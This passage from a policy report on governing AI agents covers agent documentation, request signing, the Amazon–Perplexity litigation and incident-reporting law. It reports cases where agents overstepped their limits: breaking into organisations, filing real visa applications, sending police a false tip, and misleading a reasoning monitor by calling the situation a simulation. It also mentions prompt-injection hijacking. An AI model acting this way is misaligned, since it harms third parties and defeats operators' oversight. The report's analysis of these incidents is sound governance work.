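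Gray Swan's work with Nvidia is a good test of that worry. The two companies developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks together, and Nvidia's Nemotron then came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a flattering result there. A changelog entry of 2 December is more concerning because it announces prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan supplied that version's safety training or safeguards, the company is evaluating its own work and should say so prominently beside the result.

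The research organisation FAR.AI has also launched a leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a similar aim of replacing developers' claims with a measure anyone can check. Readers can trust a ranking more if two organisations with different customers rank the same safeguards similarly. An agent's card could cite both trackers, as long as it gives the model version, the date and the number of attempts. A public tracker can't replace the developer's own results, because some tests of the finished agent need access that only the developer can grant.

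### When three companies share an agent

*Responsible AI Initiative*, from the Berkeley AI research group BAIR, assigns transparency duties to both model developers and deployers. The model developer, the agent developer and the traveller's employer each hold some of the information about the booking agent. If each wrote a separate document, the reader would have to combine them and might not notice that they described different configurations.

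The agent developer is the best choice to write the main card. It selects the model, builds the harness and sets the defaults, so it can test them together before any customer uses the agent. The other two companies would supply the information it can't know.

| Part of the card | Model developer supplies | Agent developer writes | Deployer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact version and notice of changes | Version and settings in use | Any other model it has chosen |
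| Tools, permissions, approvals | Known weaknesses in tool use | Defaults and fixed limits | Its own tools, spending caps and approval rules |
| Memory and data | What it keeps from requests | What the agent stores, where and for how long | Which staff or customer data it has connected |
| Sandbox, monitoring, stop controls | Its own monitoring of the model | How each works and how it did in tests | Who watches, and who can stop the agent |
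| Tests and known failures | Model results with their conditions | Results for the complete agent | Failures in its own use, and what nobody has tested |
| Log of changes | Dates of model updates | Every change to the agent and the tests repeated | Changes to its own settings |

The deployer's part of the documentation could be a single page. For example, an employer that has switched off approval for tickets under $200 should record that the developer tested the agent with approval on. The employer could then run a few tests of its own or knowingly accept the risk. Many small businesses couldn't afford full testing, which is a reason for the developer to test the two or three configurations that customers are most likely to choose, including the riskiest.

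A common template would make the handover easier. Partnership on AI describes an idea from NIST in which universal templates define the shared fields, and "profiles" specify how those fields apply in a sector such as finance or healthcare. A travel profile could define "approval" as consent to a specific fare, passenger and total price. Without a definition, one company could use the word to mean a click on each purchase, and another could use it to mean a box the customer ticked at sign-up.

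Companies may worry that whatever they write will count against them when something goes wrong. Mondaq lists uncertainty over whether developers, deployers, users or model providers are liable among the risks peculiar to agents. A card can't settle that, and a contract might put the cost on a company that did nothing wrong. It would at least record that the employer had changed the $200 rule, or that it hadn't. (Some laws also require a supplier to pass documents to its business customers.)

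The arrangement depends on the model developer warning the others before it changes anything. If it updates a model without changing the name, the agent developer may unknowingly keep publishing test results for a model its customers no longer use. Before relying on a supplier's model, an agent developer should insist on a contract that guarantees either a fixed version or enough notice of changes to repeat its tests.

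## How can people and websites recognise an agent and trace what it did?

An agent's card helps the people who buy and deploy the agent. The airline whose website the agent visits may never see the card, and can't look it up without knowing which agent has arrived. If the booking goes wrong, the traveller and the airline also need a record of what the agent did.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined three ways to provide this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They didn't recommend adopting any of them straight away, because they thought researchers should first work out how to limit the harm these measures could do, especially to privacy.

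### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a label that an agent's software adds to what it produces or sends, such as a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry the label, who can read it and how specific it is. The label might reveal only that some agent is involved, or it could point to a particular agent's card and the companies responsible for it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator that hears about an agent running financial scams could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) similarly urges governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable.

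In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them. Because the software has to decide immediately, it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. It could also combine information from many agents to detect harm they cause together. For example, 50,000 agents each searching for fares every second could bring down an airline's website, even though one would only be a nuisance.

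Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. They let an investigator reconstruct a failure, and they can reveal harm that takes months to appear, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants. Monitoring doesn't require keeping a log, which matters to business customers who don't want a supplier to store their data.

| Measure | Who would hold the information | What it could show about a booking |
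|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company running the agent adds it, and the airline reads it | That an agent wants this seat, and which company runs it |
| Real-time monitoring | The company running the agent, and the airline on its own site | That the agent is about to spend more than its user allowed |
| Activity log | The company running the agent keeps one, and the airline keeps another | Which pages the agent read before choosing a fare (the company's log), and what it asked the airline for (the airline's log) |

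By default, neither the traveller nor a regulator has any of these records. Some developers show users part of the log as an action trace, and some companies monitor their own agents, as Anthropic does on its main internal platform.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software can record its own activity automatically, so an agent's actions are arguably easier to follow than a human assistant's. But agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't handle, and a complete list of actions may not show why the agent took them.

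### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their Index have no documented default of telling users or third parties that they are AI. This matters less to someone who has just opened ChatGPT than to a hotel clerk who receives an agent's email and may think a guest wrote it. Platforms for building business agents generally leave this disclosure to their customers. Only three of the 30 agents support watermarks in the media they generate.

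Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (roughly the developers in this case) to design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear, no later than the first interaction, that they are AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, except where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin.

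The hotel clerk seems to be covered, since she is a person and an email doesn't make it obvious that an agent wrote it. But when an agent fills in a booking form on the airline's website, it deals with a server, and the duty to inform protects people. An agent could therefore comply with this part of Article 50 without telling the airline's site that it is an agent.

### What a website sees

Websites have traditionally recognised visitors by their user-agent string, a line of text with which a browser or other program identifies itself, and their IP address, the numerical address from which a request comes. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable user-agent strings and address ranges, so websites can look for them. Six look like ordinary human visitors because they use a string like that of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses. At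 least 17 are in neither group.

An agent may look like Chrome without trying to disguise itself. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent may run inside Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, and present itself that way so that pages display properly. Browser Use, one of the indexed agents, is harder to excuse because it is advertised as getting past bot-blocking systems and browsing "like a human".

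Both signs also have technical weaknesses. Anyone can copy a user-agent string. An IP address is harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, so an address may identify the cloud company instead of the agent's developer.

Many websites also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The developers of six agents state that their crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, respect it. But agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by comparing its assistant to a human one, who wouldn't check robots.txt before opening a page for her employer. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, about the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, or about how the agent gets access to pages.

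### A signed request, step by step

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general internet standard also known as RFC 9421. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, are adapting that standard for automated visitors. Under their draft, a booking agent's visit to an airline would go like this:

1. **Key.** The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the private key can make one.
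2. **Signature.** When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign certain parts of the request. These include the airline's web address, the times at which the signature was made and will expire, and the address where the developer publishes its public key.
3. **Lookup.** The airline's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part of the request or used a different key.
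4. **Decision.** The airline applies its own rules. It can let the agent in, limit how many requests it makes or turn it away. If a request arrives unsigned, the airline can refuse it and ask for a signature.

A valid signature proves that whoever signed those parts of the request holds the private key matching a public key published at the developer's address. That makes it much harder for a stranger to pass as the developer's agent. But the signature doesn't identify the traveller or prove that she authorised the purchase, both of which the draft leaves out of scope. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent is well behaved. If a hotel's page hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the request to book the penthouse still carries a valid signature.

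The signature may also cover only part of the request. If it covers only the airline's address, it is valid for any page and any content sent to that airline until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Someone who intercepted a signed search could attach the signature to a purchase, although they would still need the traveller's login or card. Developers can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digital fingerprint of its contents. The draft makes this optional, partly because most automated visitors only read pages. A developer whose agent spends money should probably sign all three.

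A developer can abandon an address with a bad reputation and publish keys at a new one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and write that the protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. Signatures are therefore more useful for letting in known agents than for keeping out bad ones.

Google appears to be the second large company to use the system. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that Google publishes signing keys for its own agent, and *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal website, describes Google's use as experimental. The post also reports that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve. These are weak sources, but their account is plausible because Google co-wrote the draft.

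The working group was supposed to submit finished specifications for the standard by 30 April 2026, but in September it was still on the first version of its own draft. A developer that starts signing now may therefore have to change its software later. Some agents already send an older form of one of the headers.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could log in to a customer's account and place orders. Amazon alleged that the assistant did so without identifying itself, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish it from a human shopper, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

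Amazon argues that a company that offers to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal with the restaurants they take orders for. It also argues that Comet put customers' accounts at risk.

Perplexity replies that users should be free to choose their AI, and that laws against breaking into computers were never meant for this. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that it also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising income, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads.

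In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. Courts suspended the order during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), so it never took effect. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it.

Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. From this, the appeals court concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity probably hadn't. The court was also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm, including the claim that the assistant might not pick the best price.

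Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that this ruling is narrow. It was a preliminary judgment about two anti-hacking laws, and it left Amazon free to argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. This creates an odd incentive, because ChatGPT Agent runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts and so may have less protection under the ruling than Comet, even though it signs its requests.

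The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. By 1 December, in the latest ruling, a federal judge in California had dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). So far, the courts have mainly decided who counts as entering a website and haven't settled whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

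On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The block suggests that a large retailer can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, though a small hotel probably couldn't.

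### Should websites be able to turn agents away?

Amazon demands that agents identify themselves and that they leave when asked. Perplexity's argument about users' freedom is fairly strong against the second demand but weaker against the first, because shoppers can still be free to send an agent even if the shop knows it is dealing with one.

A label that lets websites recognise an agent also makes the agent easy to block. A website might turn agents away because they overload its servers or mishandle passwords, or because they skip its advertisements or compete with its own service. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and United's chief executive said he didn't want another middleman. Chan and colleagues consider it useful that a website could refuse agents that lack adequate security, but it could use the same label to refuse every agent except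 those of its business partners.

The appeals court wrote that banning Comet from Amazon "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with several other organisations, including Mozilla. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a separate brief that the institute wrote with the American Civil Liberties Union, opposing Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. These groups can oppose that reading without believing that agents should be able to hide.

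If websites block agents that identify themselves by signing their requests but miss those that look like Chrome, developers have a good reason not to sign. More developers would probably sign if websites offered something in return, such as fewer puzzles or access to a customer's account with the customer's permission.

### A record of the agent is a record of its user

As people delegate more to agents, information about an agent reveals more about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. A government might need to ask only one of those companies to learn what someone bought, read and wrote.

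The developers of some agents receive this information whether or not they keep a log. Comet's assistant, for example, can't shop without sending Perplexity pictures of the screen, which may include a customer's address and past orders. Privacy then depends on how long the developer keeps the pictures and who can look at them.

On 27 November 2026 two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and hadn't opened the assistant. Such addresses can contain search terms, account numbers or clues to someone's health, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. No court has ruled on the claims, and IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that the complaint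 doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data to build profiles or train models.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each outsider can see and how detailed those records are. A researcher who wants to know how often agents book the wrong hotel needs only totals. An investigator looking into one disputed booking may need the traveller's name, but not anyone else's records. They suggest requiring investigators to show a compelling need or get approval from an independent adjudicator before seeing identifiable records. They also think companies should collect more about risky activities than harmless ones, so an agent that trades shares would leave a fuller record than one that looks up recipes.

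### Agents that no provider logs

All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users. But someone can download a model, connect it to a harness and run the agent on her own computer. No company then sees the whole task, and the user decides whether to keep a log or add an identifier. Seven of the 30 indexed agents have open-source harnesses, which makes it easier to run an agent this way.

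Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help spot large deployments, because thousands of agents use a noticeable amount of computing power. This method wouldn't reveal a single agent running on a laptop. The websites that agent visits would still log its activity, but in the logs it might look like a person using Chrome.

Under the draft protocol, the owner of a home-made agent could sign its requests without registering with anyone. She would have to publish a key at a web address, which every site her agent visited could recognise. If she were the agent's only user, its identifier would in effect be hers. The protocol doesn't offer a way to prove that an agent is trustworthy while keeping its owner anonymous, and a criminal would avoid being identified this way by not signing.

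Researchers can still learn something about such agents from public data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tracks about 177,000 public tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It covers tools published up to February 2026, sorts them by the kind of work they support, and separates out those that can take actions. It uses monthly downloads as a rough measure of use, so it didn't need any company's private logs. Most comparable evidence comes from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, each describing the use of its own products, but public tools can be used with agents from almost any provider.

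Tracking downloads of agent tools could warn a regulator early if, for instance, downloads of tools for making payments rose sharply. But downloads are only loosely related to use. One company might download a tool once and run it a million times, while another downloads it every night for automated testing and never uses it for real work. Tracking downloads also misses tools that companies build privately, which may include the ones connected to payroll or customer records.

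## When an agent goes wrong, who must be told, and how soon?

Logs and identifiers help an investigator only after someone knows that an agent has done something wrong. In 2026 the developer was often the first to find out, sometimes months after the event. It then had to decide whether to tell the owners of the systems its agent had entered, the government, the public, or all of them.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half the cases reached somebody outside the company. The article's author, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, thinks the true total is over 80, though that is a personal tally.

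### Seven cases and their dates

| Case | Agent acted | Developer found out | Those affected heard | Public heard | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the break-in itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Victim knew first |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About a month before giving notice | 10 September | By 23 September | 84 days |
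| Gemini and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | About September | Unclear |
| Claude and three organisations | April onwards | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | 88 to 117 days after the earliest event |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 and one organisation | January | August | By September | September | Six to nine months |
| Claude's visa applications | May to August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Up to 161 days |
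| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days |

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage.

In the Australian case, the developer knew about the breach before the victim did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

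Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta put Google's delay in telling the public at nearly two months, while TechRadar puts it at roughly four. Both could be right if the shorter figure counts from the day Google learned of the hacking and the longer one from the hacking itself. Google confirmed the hacking only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

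Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered three organisations' systems. One model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's systems. A third, unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

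Anthropic did not find the fourth organisation at first because its initial search missed some transcripts. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

The last two cases were milder. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in an unsolved murder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although by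 their own dates it was closer to three months.

The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The two sides met on the 8th, which may explain the difference.

### Most of the delay came before discovery

Anthropic took 72 days to discover what it reported to the Philadelphia police, and another nine days to tell them. If a law had required the company to notify them within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81. In the Australian case, the same deadline would have brought the notice about four weeks sooner, but the government would still have gone about eight weeks without being told.

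Anthropic began reviewing its stored transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The search took about a day, and Anthropic could have done it in May, when evidence of the April incident already existed. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress repeated an unanswered question about whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and whether anyone was responsible for checking the logs.

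Developers can search more thoroughly for incidents, but it takes a lot of work. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its review from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the company found no other case as severe. The visa applications and the police tip emerged later, after the company had extended its checks to tests that used real websites.

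Automatic monitoring would shorten the wait, but it would miss some incidents. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had examined in depth, and the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the harmful software package, because the model repeatedly described its situation as a simulation and the monitor accepted that description.

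Sometimes an outsider finds the problem. Transluce, an AI research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but it can include only cases that somebody has already documented.

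### A quick account may be wrong

Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incidents. The company described them as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, because Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation. Its researchers reran parts of the transcripts with clearer signs that the environment was real, and Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

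Anthropic's mistake doesn't justify OpenAI's slower approach in Australia, because it concerned the explanation, which could have waited. The organisation that owned the portal needed the date, the affected system and whatever OpenAI knew about the data involved, so that it could check its own records. It didn't need to know why the agent had entered. A short notice followed by a fuller report would have allowed both a prompt warning and an accurate explanation.

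### The October guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set on the task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. Examples include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments.

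Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A control incident need not harm an outsider.

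"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the booking agent reserves a penthouse because an attacker hid instructions in a hotel's web page, the agencies wouldn't treat that as a control incident. It probably would be one if the agent failed to find a standard room and reserved the penthouse on its own, despite the employer's price cap. The distinction makes sense for engineers, who would fix the two problems differently. But a government that collected reports only of control incidents would miss prompt injection, one of the main known dangers of agents that handle money.

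The visa applications fit the definition well, in Hoefer's view, because the model moved from a practice environment into a live government process. Claude's hacking of the three organisations is harder to classify. It was told to break into a system, with no limit on where to look, but it was also told that it had no internet access. The police tip is also hard to classify. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the model had broken no rule, though the word "implicit" in the definition weakens that argument, since any operator would expect a model not to invent a witness.

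The agencies recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the cause and write a report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. Preserving evidence matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may behave differently under the same conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this inconsistency among the problems participants raised at a NIST workshop in May.

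According to a TechRadar article, an organisation that an agent breaks into has its own logs, which the agent didn't write. If Claude's account of an intrusion conflicts with the victim's server records, the records are better evidence. But a victim that doesn't know about the intrusion may delete those records on its normal schedule, which is another reason to notify victims early.

The guidance is voluntary, but companies should still meet any existing legal duty to report cyberattacks to CISA. The agencies also ask them to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. A writer from the security vendor Mitiga objects in TechRadar that none of the known victims was doing that when an agent reached it. Mitiga would gain from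 more attention to victims, but the objection seems fair.

### What the White House demands

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. The task force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, notify those affected and repair the harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the task force specified no penalty.

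It is also unclear how far the demand is legally binding. The administration described it as a requirement, but on 17 October Clayton described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations. Meanwhile, it has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government.

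The White House's demand calls for notice to those affected as well as to the government, whereas the reporting laws for advanced AI mostly leave out notice to victims. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know that the tip was false in case it had reached a detective.

### Four laws and their triggers

No general federal law requires an AI company to report that its agent has misbehaved, though Reuters describes some narrower duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal information leaks. Neither duty would help a government office that receives 20 bogus applications from an agent.

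Four laws deal with advanced AI specifically:

| Law | Starts | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or in an emergency a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new state office |
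| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

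None of the seven cases led to a known death or injury or came near $1 billion in damage, so the only remaining criterion is deception. The Hugging Face break-in probably comes closest to meeting it, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. But an escape doesn't necessarily involve deception, and a regulator would also have to find a material increase in catastrophic risk. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of what it had done. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

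New York and Illinois will therefore have much shorter deadlines than California for a report that no company in the table would clearly have had to file. Broadening what triggers a report would have done more in 2026 than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three. The state laws also send these reports to state officials, so even if the Medicare breach had qualified, a report to California would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

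Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The visa applications and the police tip don't seem to fit any of these. Entering a statistics portal probably doesn't count as serious and irreversible disruption.

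One of the Claude cases might qualify. Anthropic's September assessment adds that, after reaching a company's database, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the case could count if the data belonged to people there. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't named the company.

The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which would plainly cover the Hugging Face incident. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, signatories must send a first report of a serious breach within five days. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the code doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it.

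### The EU investigates OpenAI's report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which enforces these rules. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the report insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. They think it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all.

The investigation could show other companies what a proper report contains, which Article 55 doesn't spell out. But it could also lead them to ask their lawyers for reasons not to report, since OpenAI attracted an investigation by reporting something that arguably fell outside the law. The Office could reduce this second effect by making clear that the break-in counted as a serious incident, because not reporting would then be risky too.

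Victims and the public have so far gained little in practice. They can already read OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and a filing with the AI Office helps them only if officials act on it.

### Counting near-misses

The October guidance defines a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer reports that GovAI, the think tank where Chan and Manning work, recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. He argues that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident.

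Anthropic's own cases are a good argument for reporting faults even when they cause no harm. All four of its hacking incidents happened in tests that were built by the same outside company, Irregular, and connected to the internet by mistake. The first was in January. If somebody had noticed the open connection then, even in a run where Claude did no harm, a warning could have led Irregular to check its other tests before April. The first review found only six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have got online, so a company that waits for harm gets very few chances to notice such a fault.

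Reporting every such run separately would overwhelm the recipients. One report per fault, with an estimate of how many runs it affected, would be far more manageable.

Classifying an incident is a harder problem. When OpenAI's supposedly offline agent contacted a chatbot in September, that could count as a control incident, because the agent crossed a boundary, or as a near-miss, because the contact may not have been "significant". If companies report both types to the same place in the same format, they don't need to decide which type an incident is before reporting it.

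Near-misses may also need a different channel from serious incidents. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continual exchange among developers, researchers and governments of what they learn. Most near-misses fit information sharing better. For example, a warning about an open connection would have been more useful to Irregular's other customers than to a state emergency office.

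Contracts could cover some of this without a new law. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Anthropic blamed its open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. A contract could have required one of them to test the isolation before each evaluation and report any fault to the other.

### Incidents that no large developer sees

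The seven cases all involve three of the world's largest AI companies, and all but one of the laws' triggers depend on severe harm. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law will miss a growing share of agents. Matias founded Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, which studies how algorithms affect the public.

The RAISE Act decides which models it covers partly by the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang want the criteria to include how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where it is deployed. The false police tip supports their view, because it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model in Anthropic's cheapest line, and a far more powerful model could hardly have sent a worse tip through the same form.

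They also argue that reports should come from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what other people's agents do with it. If a business builds an agent on such a model and the agent buys 500 wrong tickets, only the business, its customers and the airline may know. None of them would have to report it under a rule that applies only to model developers.

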